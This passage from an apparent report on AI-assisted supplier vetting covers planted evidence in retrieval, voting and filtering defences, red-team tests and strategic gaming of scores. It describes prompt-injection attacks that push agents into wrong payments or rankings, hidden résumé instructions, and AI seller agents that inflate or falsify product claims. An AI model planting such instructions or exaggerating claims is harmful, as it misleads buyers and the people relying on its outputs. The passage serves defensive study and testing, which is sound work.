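### Recording "nothing found"

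The agent shouldn't record the empty search as a clean record or a risk score of zero. Either would look the same whether it had read a complete court register or ten search results that the supplier mostly controlled. A useful entry for the pump maker might read:

> A search on 4 December found no adverse reports. It used the supplier's name, its owner's name and its street address in English, and covered the first 30 results for each. Four pages did not load, and the local newspaper's archive was not available. Most unfit firms of this size would also pass this search.

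The assessor's record should distinguish a search that found nothing from one that never ran. If a court's website is down when a buyer's AI agent tries to search it for cases involving a supplier, the agent should record "not checked", and the buyer can try again the next day. If the agent enters zero instead, a technical fault counts in the supplier's favor.

A web page can change after the agent reads it, so the Berkeley Protocol's advice on preserving pages is useful here. Investigators save a copy with its address, the time of capture and a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The pump maker's agent can save its lists of search results the same way. If a report about cracked fittings turns up in March, the buyer can then check whether the agent missed it in December or whether it wasn't in the results.

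## Limiting and measuring the effect of planted evidence

Some planted evidence will pass the pump maker's tests, because a supplier can set up a directory that looks independent or pay a real customer to lie. The pump maker can also design its agent so that a few false items can't change the conclusion. Each design assumes a limit on how much of the evidence a supplier controls, so the pump maker needs to check whether its applicants stay within that limit.

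### Voting across separate sources

Most of the research concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds documents and a language model answers a question from them. In an attack called PoisonedRAG, an attacker plants passages written to make the model give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice, such as that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the attack with one planted passage in ten. Undefended models gave the planted answer to between 37% and 80% of short-answer questions.

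Their defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately, so one planted passage can affect only one of the ten answers. A program then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions it takes a vote, and for open questions one version keeps only the keywords that several answers share. RobustRAG cut the share of planted answers to between 3% and 15%.

Voting can also provide a guarantee that holds regardless of what the planted material contains. Suppose the pump maker picks ten names from the supplier's full customer list and asks each customer whether the fittings usually arrived on time. It assumes the supplier has persuaded at most two of them to lie. Each lie moves a vote from one side to the other, which changes the margin by two, so two liars can change it by four.

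- If eight customers say yes and two say no, the margin is six. Even if both liars said yes, honest answers would have produced a 6 to 4 vote for yes, so the result is safe.
- If seven say yes and three say no, the margin is four. Honest answers might have produced a 5 to 5 tie, so the pump maker can't rely on the result.

In general, lies can't change the result of a vote if the margin is more than twice the number of possible liars, but the majority can still be honestly mistaken.

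Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, analyse facts on which honest sources should always agree, such as who a payment is for. For such facts, it is enough to have more than twice as many sources as possible liars, so three sources can withstand one liar and five can withstand two. If at most two of ten sources could be lying, a 7 to 3 vote would show that something else was wrong, because two liars can't produce three dissenting votes.

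With RobustRAG, one model answered 81% of multiple-choice questions correctly when there was no attack, but Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for only 71% of questions if one passage in ten was planted. On short-answer questions about the news, the figures were 71% and 38%. With five planted passages out of ten, they could guarantee nothing. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains that voting guarantees apply to a single decision, whereas a search has to choose several documents to read.

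### Newer versions of the vote

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) checks the separate answers for contradictions and keeps the largest group of documents that agree with one another, choosing the group with higher-ranked documents if there is a tie. On news questions, GPT-4o-mini with this defence was right 76% of the time without an attack, and 70% to 76% when one document in ten contained a planted instruction. Without the defence, the same attack lowered its accuracy from 77% to between 49% and 64%. The method also scored 80 out of 100 at writing biographies, compared with 61 for RobustRAG, because RobustRAG's keyword counting loses a lot of information.

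*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of documents and selects a group near the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. Its guarantee requires more than half of the groups to contain no planted text. If two of ten documents are planted, 28 of the 45 possible pairs (62%) are clean, but if three are planted, only 21 (47%) are, and the guarantee fails. In one test with 20% of the documents planted, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

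*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document changes a second model's internal state, then removes the documents whose effect differs most from the majority's. The paper compares this method with several other defences, and the table shows the results for a small model, Mistral-7B, on 100 general-knowledge questions with one planted document in ten.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Seconds per question |
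|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 53% | 40% | 0.49 |
| RobustRAG | 64% | 69% | 11% | 3.15 |
| TrustRAG, which also uses the model's own knowledge | 76% | 71% | 18% | 2.80 |
| RAGSentinel | 69% | 63% | 4% | 0.99 |

RAGSentinel let through the fewest planted answers, but RobustRAG and TrustRAG gave correct answers more often under attack. With another model and set of questions, RAGSentinel lowered accuracy from 86% to 72% when there was no attack. It kept the attack success rate below 14% with up to two planted documents, but with about four, planted answers outnumbered correct ones. Attackers who knew how the method worked but had no access to the second model raised their success rate on one set of questions only from 8% to 11%.

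### When the subject controls most of the sources

All these methods assume that the party being assessed controls only a minority of the search results. The valve supplier wrote, paid for or filed the content of eight of the first ten results for its name, and even a 10 to 0 vote can withstand only four planted results.

A majority filter can then do harm. RAGSentinel passes on at most the five documents out of ten that best fit the consensus, so all five could be the supplier's own. If a ninth result were a local newspaper's report of cracked fittings, the filter would probably treat it as the outlier and remove it. TrustRAG also uses the model's own knowledge, but that wouldn't help much with such an obscure firm.

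Even without manipulation, most pages about a supplier address different questions. Nine pages that never mention a fraud conviction don't contradict a tenth that reports one, so they shouldn't count as votes for innocence. Shen and colleagues deal with a similar problem by having the model answer "I don't know" when a document isn't relevant, then leaving that document out of the comparison.

Pandey and colleagues measured how often there are enough independent sources for a vote. They looked at 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists. After they grouped lists from the same body or country, about three-quarters of the entities were listed by only one authority, and about 15% by three or more. The share with three independent sources is probably lower than 15%, because authorities also copy one another.

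They found the same problem with 450 software packages. About 16% appeared to have three separate records of where their code came from, but two of those records depended on GitHub. Someone who took over a package's GitHub account could forge both, so no package had three independent records.

For most facts about the valve supplier, the pump maker should ask the one party with the authority to confirm them, such as the certifier for the certificate. It should use voting only for questions that many people can answer independently, such as whether deliveries arrived on time.

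### Trust scores and caps on each owner

An assessor can give more weight to established websites. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed TrustRank, one way to do this, in 2004 to fight web spam. People check a small set of sites, and the program then passes trust along the links from those sites. Each page divides its trust among the pages it links to, and some trust is lost at every step. The method assumes that reputable sites rarely link to bad ones.

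Link-based trust scores make a network of new fake newspapers less useful, but a subject can try to get links from trusted places. Eliminalia put its hidden links on a college's student forum, where a score might count them as links from the college. A small honest firm may score poorly because it has almost no links from well-known sites. If a trade association links to all its members, fit and unfit suppliers get the same benefit.

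Search rank is an even worse guide to reliability when the search is for a supplier's own name. A second version of ReliabilityRAG repeatedly samples from 50 documents, giving each one 90% of the weight of the document ranked above it. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on news questions was 77% without an attack. It fell to 69% when the planted document ranked first, but did not fall when it ranked 25th or 50th. Shen and colleagues assume that attackers will find the top places hardest to reach, but a supplier usually ranks first for its own name. If the valve supplier's eight pages took the top eight places out of 50, they would have 57% of the total weight.

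Capping the weight of any one owner helps more. Pandey and colleagues give each owner one vote, however many records it publishes. Merging copies isn't enough, because one owner can publish several original documents that make the same false claim. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) similarly treats two of an agent's stored records as independent only if they share no original source.

With a cap, the agent counts the supplier's eight results as one vote. The only other sources are the review site and the open directory, and the supplier could have posted on both, so the pump maker still has to find independent evidence elsewhere.

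A cap also works only if the assessor knows who owns each source. Pandey and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a source's identity, but the open web doesn't prevent such forgery. Bara notes that people who want to look independent can hide or falsify where their information came from, and that even honest records can miss a shared source.

Identity claims that nobody checks provide little protection. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied a public system in which people can leave feedback on AI agents. Reviewers could attach a proof of payment, but nobody verified it. On one network, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the feedback with such a proof as coming from fake identities, the same share as for feedback with no evidence.

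### Separating reading from deciding

When an agent reads all the documents at once, a sentence in the supplier's brochure can affect how it interprets the credit report. To avoid this, the pump maker can have the model read each document in a separate call and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the number of batches ordered, the number that arrived late and who recorded these figures. A second step then makes the assessment from the forms alone, without the brochure's instructions, praise or tone.

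Pandey and colleagues combined this approach with voting and tested it on payments. Five documents described each payment, and in some cases one contained a planted instruction to change the payee, the account or the amount. When models read all five documents together, Claude Opus 4.8 resisted the attacks, but the other four models tested made the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of them. When the models read the documents separately and a program combined the results, none made a wrong payment.

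In this test, the program rejected no more than 4% of payments that nobody had tampered with, but up to 12% when it had only three documents and required all of them to agree. Two other designs did worse. One rejected any payment based on untrusted documents, so it never paid anyone. The other used a list of approved payees and rejected every new payee, so it would be useless to a buyer whose applicants are all new.

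Separate reading depends on the model filling in each form correctly. If one model reads every document, it can make the same mistake in all of them. Even a correctly completed form can contain a false claim from the document, so the pump maker still needs the standing check and its other tests of evidence.

The pump maker should set its questions, eligible sources and minimum requirements before the agent reads anything. Pandey and colleagues do the same with payments, so a document can supply a missing value but can't change the task. If the valve supplier then wrote that buyers normally accept an unfinished audit, the form would have no place for that claim.

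### Training agents to resist manipulation

Developers can also train a model to recognise and disregard planted evidence. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created training examples that each posed a decision about finance, shopping or another everyday matter. Each example had a clean set of evidence, which determined the right answer, and a manipulated version with additions such as invented endorsements or false urgency.

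During training, the model read the manipulated version and chose an option. It received a reward of 1 for the right choice if all its reasons were based on genuine evidence, and 0.5 if none were. A wrong choice received between −1 and −0.5, depending on the reasons. The table shows how often each model made the right choice in the test.

| Model | Untrained | With a special prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
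| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 73% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 64% | 71% |
| Marin-8B | 52% | 54% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 83% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 87% | – |

Training raised accuracy by 12 to 29 percentage points, but all three small models still did worse than the two large ones did without it. For Qwen3-4B, the prompt worked better than the training. An assessor that uses a small model to save money may therefore gain more by switching to a stronger model than by training the small one.

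The trained models also based far more of their stated reasons, between 91% and 99%, on genuine evidence. Part of the improvement came from giving fewer reasons. Between 15% and 23% of their replies gave only one, which would make a supplier report harder to check. Even when the models ignored the invented claims, they sometimes misjudged the genuine ones.

Huang and colleagues found no loss of ability on four tests of mathematics and story comprehension, but they ran these tests on only one trained model. The manipulations were fixed in advance and came from the same process as the training examples. A supplier that studied the trained agent might find others that worked.

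### A test with planted subjects

The pump maker can't use past applicants to measure how well its defences work, because it doesn't know which ones fooled it. It needs to try the defences on test suppliers whose fitness it already knows.

1. **Create the suppliers.** Invent fit and unfit ones with realistic websites, documents, customers and court records. Keep these in a private copy of the search results, so that nobody publishes false claims on the live web. Include honest suppliers that look suspicious, such as one that shares a name with a fraudster. Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *LEGION*, used innocent decoys like these to test agents on simulated computer-security investigations. The agents found 82% to 88% of the real signs of an attack, but 28% to 39% of the signs they reported were wrong.

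2. **Make matched files.** For each supplier, prepare a clean file and a manipulated copy that differs only in the planted or removed evidence. Include buried reports, agreeing pages, hidden text and false complaints from rivals. An unfit supplier that the agent accepts in both versions has revealed a weakness in the agent, but not a successful manipulation.

3. **Test the search and the reading separately.** Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* describes a test in which two older open models gave the planted answer about 80% of the time when a planted page was sure to appear in their search results. When the larger model had to find the page among more than 100,000 others, the figure was 22.9%. For a supplier with few other pages about it, the first figure may be closer. The planted pages also made the agents more confident and led them to search less, so an agent's own confidence is a poor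 warning sign.

4. **Let the attacker adapt.** Give someone a full description of the defence and let them revise the planted evidence after each failure. Fixed attacks can make a defence look much better than it is. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a supplier with 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

5. **Record more than attack success.** Measure partial shift, meaning how much the planted evidence moves the score even when the decision stays the same, and compare it with how much the score varies when the agent rereads a clean file. Count false rejections on clean files from honest suppliers. Also record how many cases the agent refuses to decide.

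6. **Repeat the test for every version.** A new model, prompt, search tool or reasoning setting can change the results. Keep some files that nobody uses while improving the agent, or the test will measure how well its designers have learned the files.

The number of refusals matters because an agent that never answers can't give the planted answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) compared two ways of defending a system that answers questions about building rules. One had an attack success rate of 2.3%, answered every question and was right on 86% of the manipulated cases. The other, which combined all the defences, had a rate of 0% but answered only 20% of the questions and was right on 17%.

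### How to read a zero

Suppose the agent rejects all 60 manipulated unfit suppliers in a test. The best single estimate of the attack success rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If it were 5%, the chance of no successes in 60 independent trials would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or 4.6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 5%.

Dividing three by the number of trials is a quick way to calculate this limit. To rule out a rate above 1%, the pump maker would need about 300 trials without a success. The payment experiment's five-document test had 54 attacked cases for each model, so the models with no successful attacks could still have a true success rate as high as about 5%.

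This arithmetic assumes the trials are independent. Suppose the pump maker got its 60 trials by running six attacks ten times each. If the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, each group counts as about 1.8 independent trials under the formula for counting copied sources, for a total of about 11. Zero successes in 11 trials are consistent with a true rate of up to about 24%. Writing new attacks is therefore usually better than rerunning old ones.

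Comparing two versions on the same files makes a small test more useful, because differences between the suppliers cancel out. But an apparent improvement can still be due to chance. Suppose eight attacks succeed only against the old version and two succeed only against the new one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time.

### How many honest suppliers to reject

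A stricter defence usually catches more manipulators but also rejects more honest suppliers. The pump maker loses $200,000 when it accepts an unfit supplier and $10,000 when it rejects a fit one. It should therefore tighten the defence only if doing so rejects fewer than 20 extra honest suppliers for each extra manipulator it catches.

Suppose that, of 1,000 applicants, 900 are fit and 40 of the 100 unfit ones manipulate their evidence. The pump maker's tests suggest the following results for three settings. (These figures are invented, and they leave out the other 60 unfit suppliers, whose results are assumed to stay the same.)

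| Defence | Manipulators caught | Fit suppliers rejected | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 40 | 18 of 900 (2%) | $6.58 million |
| Moderate | 28 of 40 | 45 of 900 (5%) | $2.85 million |
| Strict | 34 of 40 | 225 of 900 (25%) | $3.45 million |

The moderate defence catches 20 more manipulators than no defence and rejects an additional 27 fit suppliers, which is clearly a worthwhile trade. The strict defence catches another six manipulators but rejects another 180 fit suppliers, or 30 for each additional manipulator caught. Although the strict defence has the lowest attack success rate, the pump maker would do better with the moderate one.

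The best setting also depends on how common manipulation is. If only two of the 1,000 applicants manipulated their evidence, the moderate defence would catch one more of them than no defence would, but it would still reject 27 additional fit suppliers, so the pump maker would be better off with no defence.

The pump maker can reduce the cost further by having a person check the suppliers that the strict defence flags, instead of rejecting them automatically. Suppose each check costs $500, and the reviewer clears 205 of the 225 fit suppliers but wrongly clears four of the 34 manipulators. The 259 checks would cost about $130,000 and mistakes another $2.2 million. The total would be about $2.33 million, less than with any of the automatic settings.

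These totals count only the pump maker's losses. A fit supplier that it rejects may lose a $500,000 contract, and an employer with hundreds of applicants may lose almost nothing by turning away a good one. An assessor that ignores losses to honest subjects will tend to choose a defence that is too strict.

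## Planning for subjects who learn the rules

A test with planted suppliers measures how well the pump maker's agent handles tricks someone has already thought of. Once real suppliers learn that the agent rewards a certain phrase, certificate or number, more of them will provide it, and the agent's accuracy on last year's applicants will be a poor guide to its accuracy on this year's.

*Strategic classification* is the study of how to score people who respond to a scoring rule by changing the evidence it uses. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game with two moves. The assessor first publishes a rule. The subject then makes whichever changes bring the largest reward after subtracting the money and effort they take. The assessor therefore looks for the rule that will sort subjects correctly after they have reacted. For example, the number of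 books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy "an attic full of unread books".

### A pass mark that suppliers can game

Suppose the pump maker gives each supplier a score, and the fit suppliers are those that would score at least 600 without gaming. A supplier would make $50,000 on the $500,000 contract, and every 10 points of gaming costs $10,000, so a supplier will pay for up to 50 extra points. If the pass mark is 600, every supplier with an honest score above 550 can pass. To keep out the unfit suppliers, the pump maker has to raise the mark to 650, which only suppliers with honest scores above 600 will find worth reaching.

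The higher mark also affects fit suppliers. One of those in the table pays twice as much for each point, perhaps because none of its staff know how to write a bid.

| Honest score | Pass mark 600 | Pass mark 625 | Pass mark 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 590, unfit | Pays 1, passes | Pays 3.5, passes | Fails |
| 610, fit | Passes | Pays 1.5, passes | Pays 4, passes |
| 610, fit, double costs | Passes | Pays 3, passes | Would have to pay 8, so fails |
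| 660, fit | Passes | Passes | Passes |

If gaming cost everyone the same, a mark of 650 would correctly separate fit suppliers from unfit ones, although suppliers would waste money on gaming. Suppliers with double costs will pay for at most 25 points, so the right mark for them is 625. No single mark suits both groups. A mark of 625 admits unfit suppliers with ordinary costs and scores above 575, while a mark of 650 excludes fit suppliers with double costs and scores below 625. Frankel and Kartik describe the same problem in their theory of blurred signals.

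Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network. The approach classified spam better than a standard method, even when there was only a little gaming and the researchers had badly estimated how hard gaming was for the spammers. A rough estimate of that difficulty may therefore help an assessor.

### What a stricter mark costs honest subjects

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the *social burden* of a rule as the average amount that qualified subjects would have to spend to pass. For the three fit suppliers in the table, the burden is zero at a mark of 600, 1.5 at 625 and 4 at 650.

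The researchers prove that this trade-off is unavoidable under fairly general assumptions. They assume that looking better takes some resources and looking much better takes more. Subjects will then spend only what they need to pass, so any rule works like a pass mark. To be more accurate than the rule that would be best if nobody gamed, the assessor has to raise the mark, so qualified subjects must spend more to pass. The pump maker might bear some of this cost itself, since a supplier that spends $40,000 to pass may add it to the price of its fittings.

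The burden can also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined about 300,000 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the pass mark therefore widened the gap in what creditworthy black and white borrowers would have to pay to reach it. The researchers had to assume how much each extra point would cost a borrower, but the gap widened at every cost they tried.

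Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, prove that a rule that accepts the same share of each group can still make acceptance harder to reach for one group's rejected members than for another's, because they may be further from the mark or find each point harder to gain. An assessor that wants to equalise this difficulty has to measure it separately from acceptance rates.

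Milli and colleagues suggest setting a mark between the two extremes, rather than the strictest useful one, and raising it gradually if subjects need time to learn how to game it. They give the example of self-published romance authors, who shared ways of gaming Amazon's recommendations in private chat groups.

### When a higher score means a better supplier

The pump maker should raise its pass mark to 650 only if the extra points don't reflect better quality. Some ways of gaining points also make a supplier better, as tidying up procedures before an audit does. A supplier that goes from 560 to 600 by replacing its worn cutting tools has become fit and deserves to pass with 600. The assessor therefore needs to know how subjects gain points as well as how much money or effort they spend doing so.

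Gaming can also correct an assessor's mistake. Keswani and Celis describe Black activists who reword harmless posts because automated moderation would otherwise suppress them. In another example, two people have the same income, credit limit and card debt, and each receives a $1,200 government payment. One puts it all toward the debt, while the other puts $600 toward the debt and saves the rest. The first ends up with a higher credit score, although the two are arguably about equally likely to repay a loan. If the second person learned this and used the savings to pay down the debt, their score would rise without misleading the lender about the risk.

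The fit supplier with a score of 610 is in a similar position when it pays to raise its score to 650. Gaming a score is therefore weak evidence that a supplier is unfit, unless the supplier lied to do it.

### A field experiment in Kenya

It is hard to predict how much people will game each measure. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this with 1,557 people in Kenya. Lenders there decide whom to lend to using records of how people use their phones, and borrowers have learned to change their habits to get bigger loans. The researchers built a phone app that collected similar records and paid people based on them.

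The researchers first recorded how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. They then offered randomly chosen people money to change one habit, such as making more calls in a given week, and measured how much the habit changed. People changed their outgoing calls and texts more easily than their incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls. They also changed the average length of their calls more easily than how much the length varied.

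For a single habit, the researchers' model gives a simple formula:

habit under the rule = usual habit + (weight in the rule ÷ cost of changing the habit)

Unlike a standard scoring method, which fits its weights to people's usual habits, the robust method fits them to the habits people will adopt once the rule rewards them. It therefore relies less on habits that are easy to change.

The researchers offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they were, for instance, high earners. When people were told how the rule worked, performance fell by 23% on average for the standard rules and by about 8% for the robust ones. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from real people with money at stake. But the stakes were much smaller than a loan or a supply contract, so people might try harder to game the rules in those cases.

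The same method would help the pump maker choose its measures. The company could ask a few friendly suppliers how they would raise each one and what that would cost. It should also drop measures that are expensive for honest suppliers and add little. Milli and colleagues make this argument about universities that stop requiring admissions tests, which can cost applicants hundreds of dollars.

Subjects can learn what matters just from being asked a question. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

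### Why regular updates may not be enough

Many companies keep their rules secret and periodically retrain them on recent data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach with three habits. The most informative habit was also the easiest to change, and some people could game the rules ten times as easily as others. The table shows the average squared error of each rule.

| Rule | Error if nobody games | Error once people game |
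|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Standard, retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Standard, retrained three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Standard, retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Robust | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Robust, with badly estimated costs | 6.9 | 10.8 |

The researchers chose this case to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the size of the errors isn't typical. Still, retraining took a thousand rounds to get close to what the robust rule achieved immediately. That retraining used data from every earlier round. With only the latest round's data, the rule never stopped switching between a high and a low weight on the easy habit.

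The pump maker should therefore keep its old data when it updates its rule. It also needs a record of what suppliers looked like before they knew the rule. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, study an assessor that doesn't know how much each subject can game. In one version, subjects differ only in how far they can move from how they would look without gaming, and the assessor sees that original appearance before it sets each rule. The number of mistakes it makes while learning then grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, so a thousand rules might mean around ten mistakes. With less regular kinds of gaming, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules. Order and payment records from before the pump maker announced its criteria would provide some of the record it needs.

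### Whether to publish the rule

Secrecy helps because subjects can't easily game a rule they don't know. The 23% drop in Kenya roughly measures how much a standard rule can lose when people learn how it works. Hardt and colleagues nevertheless call secrecy "not a robust solution". Rules leak, and outsiders can often work them out from the results. The researchers do accept that some rules may work well only if they stay secret.

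Hiding a rule can also lead the assessor to make more mistakes. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider subjects who can't see the current rule and so aim at an average of past ones. University applicants do something like this when they look up last year's cutoff scores. If subjects can see the rule, those with no chance of passing don't try to game it, and the assessor sees them as they are. If the rule is hidden, they may game anyway, which makes it harder for the assessor to learn from its mistakes.

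Subjects can be harder to assess when they infer a secret rule from past rules than when the rule is published. How much harder depends on how long they remember old rules and how many different subjects can make themselves look alike. If subjects give each rule 90% as much weight as the one after it, the assessor can, in the worst case, make about ten times as many mistakes as with a published rule, assuming that some rule would classify everyone correctly. This doesn't mean that a typical assessor would do ten times worse by keeping its rule secret.

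All these models assume that subjects game sensibly, but real people often don't. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that a rule designed for perfect gamers can fail in two ways. *Over-defence* occurs when people game less than the rule expects. If the supplier at 610 has never heard of the scoring system, or thinks gaming is dishonest, it will fail at a mark of 650 even though it could afford to pass. *Under-defence* occurs when people game more than is worth their while. An anxious unfit supplier at 590 might pay 6 to win a contract worth 5. An assessor should therefore find out how many subjects game before it raises its mark to stop them.

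Publishing the mark would help the supplier at 610, which could then decide whether to pay. It would also help the unfit supplier at 590 if the mark were 625. The best choice depends partly on how quickly subjects learn. A small manufacturer that hires one supplier a year may be able to keep a secret for a long time, but a bank with a million customers can't, nor can a vendor whose screening product many buyers use.

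The assessor can also publish part of the rule. Shao, Xie and Yang list several options that researchers have studied, such as announcing a set of possible rules that includes the real one, or telling rejected subjects what change would have let them pass. The pump maker could sensibly publish what it requires without revealing where it will look.

| Publish | Keep private |
|---|---|
| Fittings must meet the specification | Which production batch the buyer will test |
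| The supplier must have a valid quality certificate | Which search terms the agent uses |
| Past customers must confirm on-time delivery | Which customers the buyer will call |

A supplier that knows the requirements can meet them by making better fittings and delivering on time. If it also knew which batch the buyer would test, it could take care over that batch alone. An assessor may have less choice about what to reveal where the law requires it to explain its decisions.

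### What happens when a trick spreads

Experiments with language models show that the value of a trick can depend on how many people use it. In the earlier result, one sentence of praise could lift a résumé by about four places out of ten, but only one applicant used it. Baxi and colleagues then added the sentence to more of the ten résumés. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain shrank steadily and was close to zero once about eight applicants used it. The gain from an explicit order to rank the applicant first shrank in a similar way.

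The trick still harms applicants who avoid it. If eight of ten equally qualified applicants gain an average of one place each, the other two must have dropped to the bottom. The trick is also most useful while it is rare, and only about 1% of real résumés contain hidden text. In the tests where experience varied, a single order to DeepSeek moved a less experienced applicant up by an average of 6.5 places. Employers therefore can't wait for the problem to go away on its own. Baxi and colleagues recommend relying less on applicants' free-form descriptions of themselves and checking more carefully near the cutoff.

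In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) found a similar pattern in product recommendations. They showed three language models ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. They then added authoritative language, including made-up clinical evidence, to the descriptions of some of the invented brands.

| Invented brands using the language | Recommendations for the well-known brand | Average share for each invented brand using it |
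|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 75% | 4% |
| 9 | 94% | 0.7% |

The first brand to optimise its description gained a great deal, but the benefit almost disappeared when all nine did it. Every brand still had a strong reason to keep optimising, because the invented brands that didn't use optimised language received no recommendations in 1,414 trials. Chu and Hou conclude that firms may have to optimise to be recommended at all.

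That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The invented brands also received no recommendations when nobody optimised, so those that stayed out lost nothing to the competition. The well-known brand recovered most of its lead without ever using the language. The products were identical, which left the models with little else to compare. In another of the experiments, an invented brand needed a rating advantage of less than 0.1 stars to win half the time. The pump maker can reduce the value of clever wording by giving its agent real differences to compare, such as test results and delivery records.

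### Sellers whose AI exaggerates for them

A supplier's claims can become inflated without anyone at the firm deciding to lie. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up two markets, each with ten real software tools for collecting data from Amazon or Instagram. An AI agent wrote each tool's description, and another agent chose among the tools to answer questions. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew which questions each could answer. They told the selling agents only to get their tools selected more often, and let them rewrite the descriptions 19 times.

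The researchers tested five models as sellers. With all five, the selling agents came to claim that their tools returned more kinds of data than before, including some that the tools usually failed to return. The researchers call this *toolflation*. With four of the models it stayed mild, and the buying agents did about as well as at the start. In 11 of the 16 markets with those four models, the buyers did slightly better, because fuller descriptions helped them tell good tools apart.

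The problem became severe with Gemini 3.8 Flash. About half of the sellers' claims did not appear in the sample output they had been given, and the sellers copied the wording of the most popular tools. On Amazon, the buying agents had found a tool that could answer 89% of the questions, but their success fell to about 30%, almost the same as choosing at random. They picked the first tool listed 61% to 79% of the time.

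The buying agents saw only the descriptions, with no reviews or records of past use, so a real buyer would have more information. But if the pump maker chose suppliers from their questionnaires alone, it would be in much the same position as the agents. Tang and colleagues suggest that marketplaces show buyers a record of what each tool has returned, although they didn't test this. The pump maker's equivalent is its own record of what each supplier has delivered.

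In a shorter test, one added sentence asking the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned made the problem mild again. But similar instructions have failed with other models. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told four older models to be honest while they competed for sales, and between 63% and 80% of the features they added were still false. A buyer also doesn't write its suppliers' instructions, so it needs another way to discourage false claims.

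### Penalties based on complaints

A marketplace often can't check whether a seller's claims are true, but it can count complaints. Some complaints are mistaken, so a penalty for every complaint also punishes honest sellers. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and so reduces its sales:

penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ)

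If the complaint rate is below τ, there is no penalty. The marketplace uses the sellers with the fewest complaints to estimate the rate of mistaken complaints, then sets τ somewhat above that rate. In the experiment, τ was 7.5%. This works only if enough sellers are honest. The number c sets the overall strictness, and λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because customers check their claims less and notice fewer lies. With λ set to 3.6, as the researchers chose, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as a seller with no reputation for the same complaints. The researchers had to assume how much less customers check trusted sellers, so that figure is only a guide.

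In simulated markets, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. They kept 91% under a flat penalty, and 89% when the researchers removed the allowance for mistaken complaints. A seller could try to lie only as much as it could while staying below τ, but AI sellers told to do this lied too much and lost their reputations. A seller that calculated perfectly would do better, though it could mislead only about 2% of buyers. The rule fails when misled customers are hardly more likely to complain than satisfied ones.

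The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. It barely changed what the AI sellers wrote unless the researchers also responded to each fall in reputation with a note asking the sellers to reconsider what they had done. The pump maker can't put such a note into a supplier's AI system. It can give less business to suppliers with many complaints, but it shouldn't expect their claims to become more honest as a result.

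The pump maker would also have far fewer complaints to work with than a marketplace does. If its staff wrongly reject 5% of good batches, an honest supplier that delivers 12 batches has a 46% chance of at least one mistaken complaint. One complaint in 12 is 8.3%, which is already above 7.5%. If the pump maker waited for a third complaint, it would penalise only about 2% of honest suppliers.

### Signs that a measure has stopped working

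The pump maker should change a measure when there is evidence that suppliers have learned to game it. Changing measures on a fixed timetable could be too slow to counter a popular trick and would needlessly disrupt measures that still work. Several signs of gaming are easy to look for.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores pile up just above the pass mark | Suppliers bought only the points they needed | Compare them with scores from before the mark was known |
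| Scores rise but test parts get no better | The measure no longer tracks quality | Give it less weight |
| Suppliers claim things their own records don't support | Someone, or an AI system, is inflating claims | Ask for the record behind each claim |
| Different suppliers' answers become alike | They are copying what worked before | Ask for facts that differ between firms |
| The agent's choice changes when the order of suppliers does | The evidence no longer separates them | Collect better evidence before choosing |

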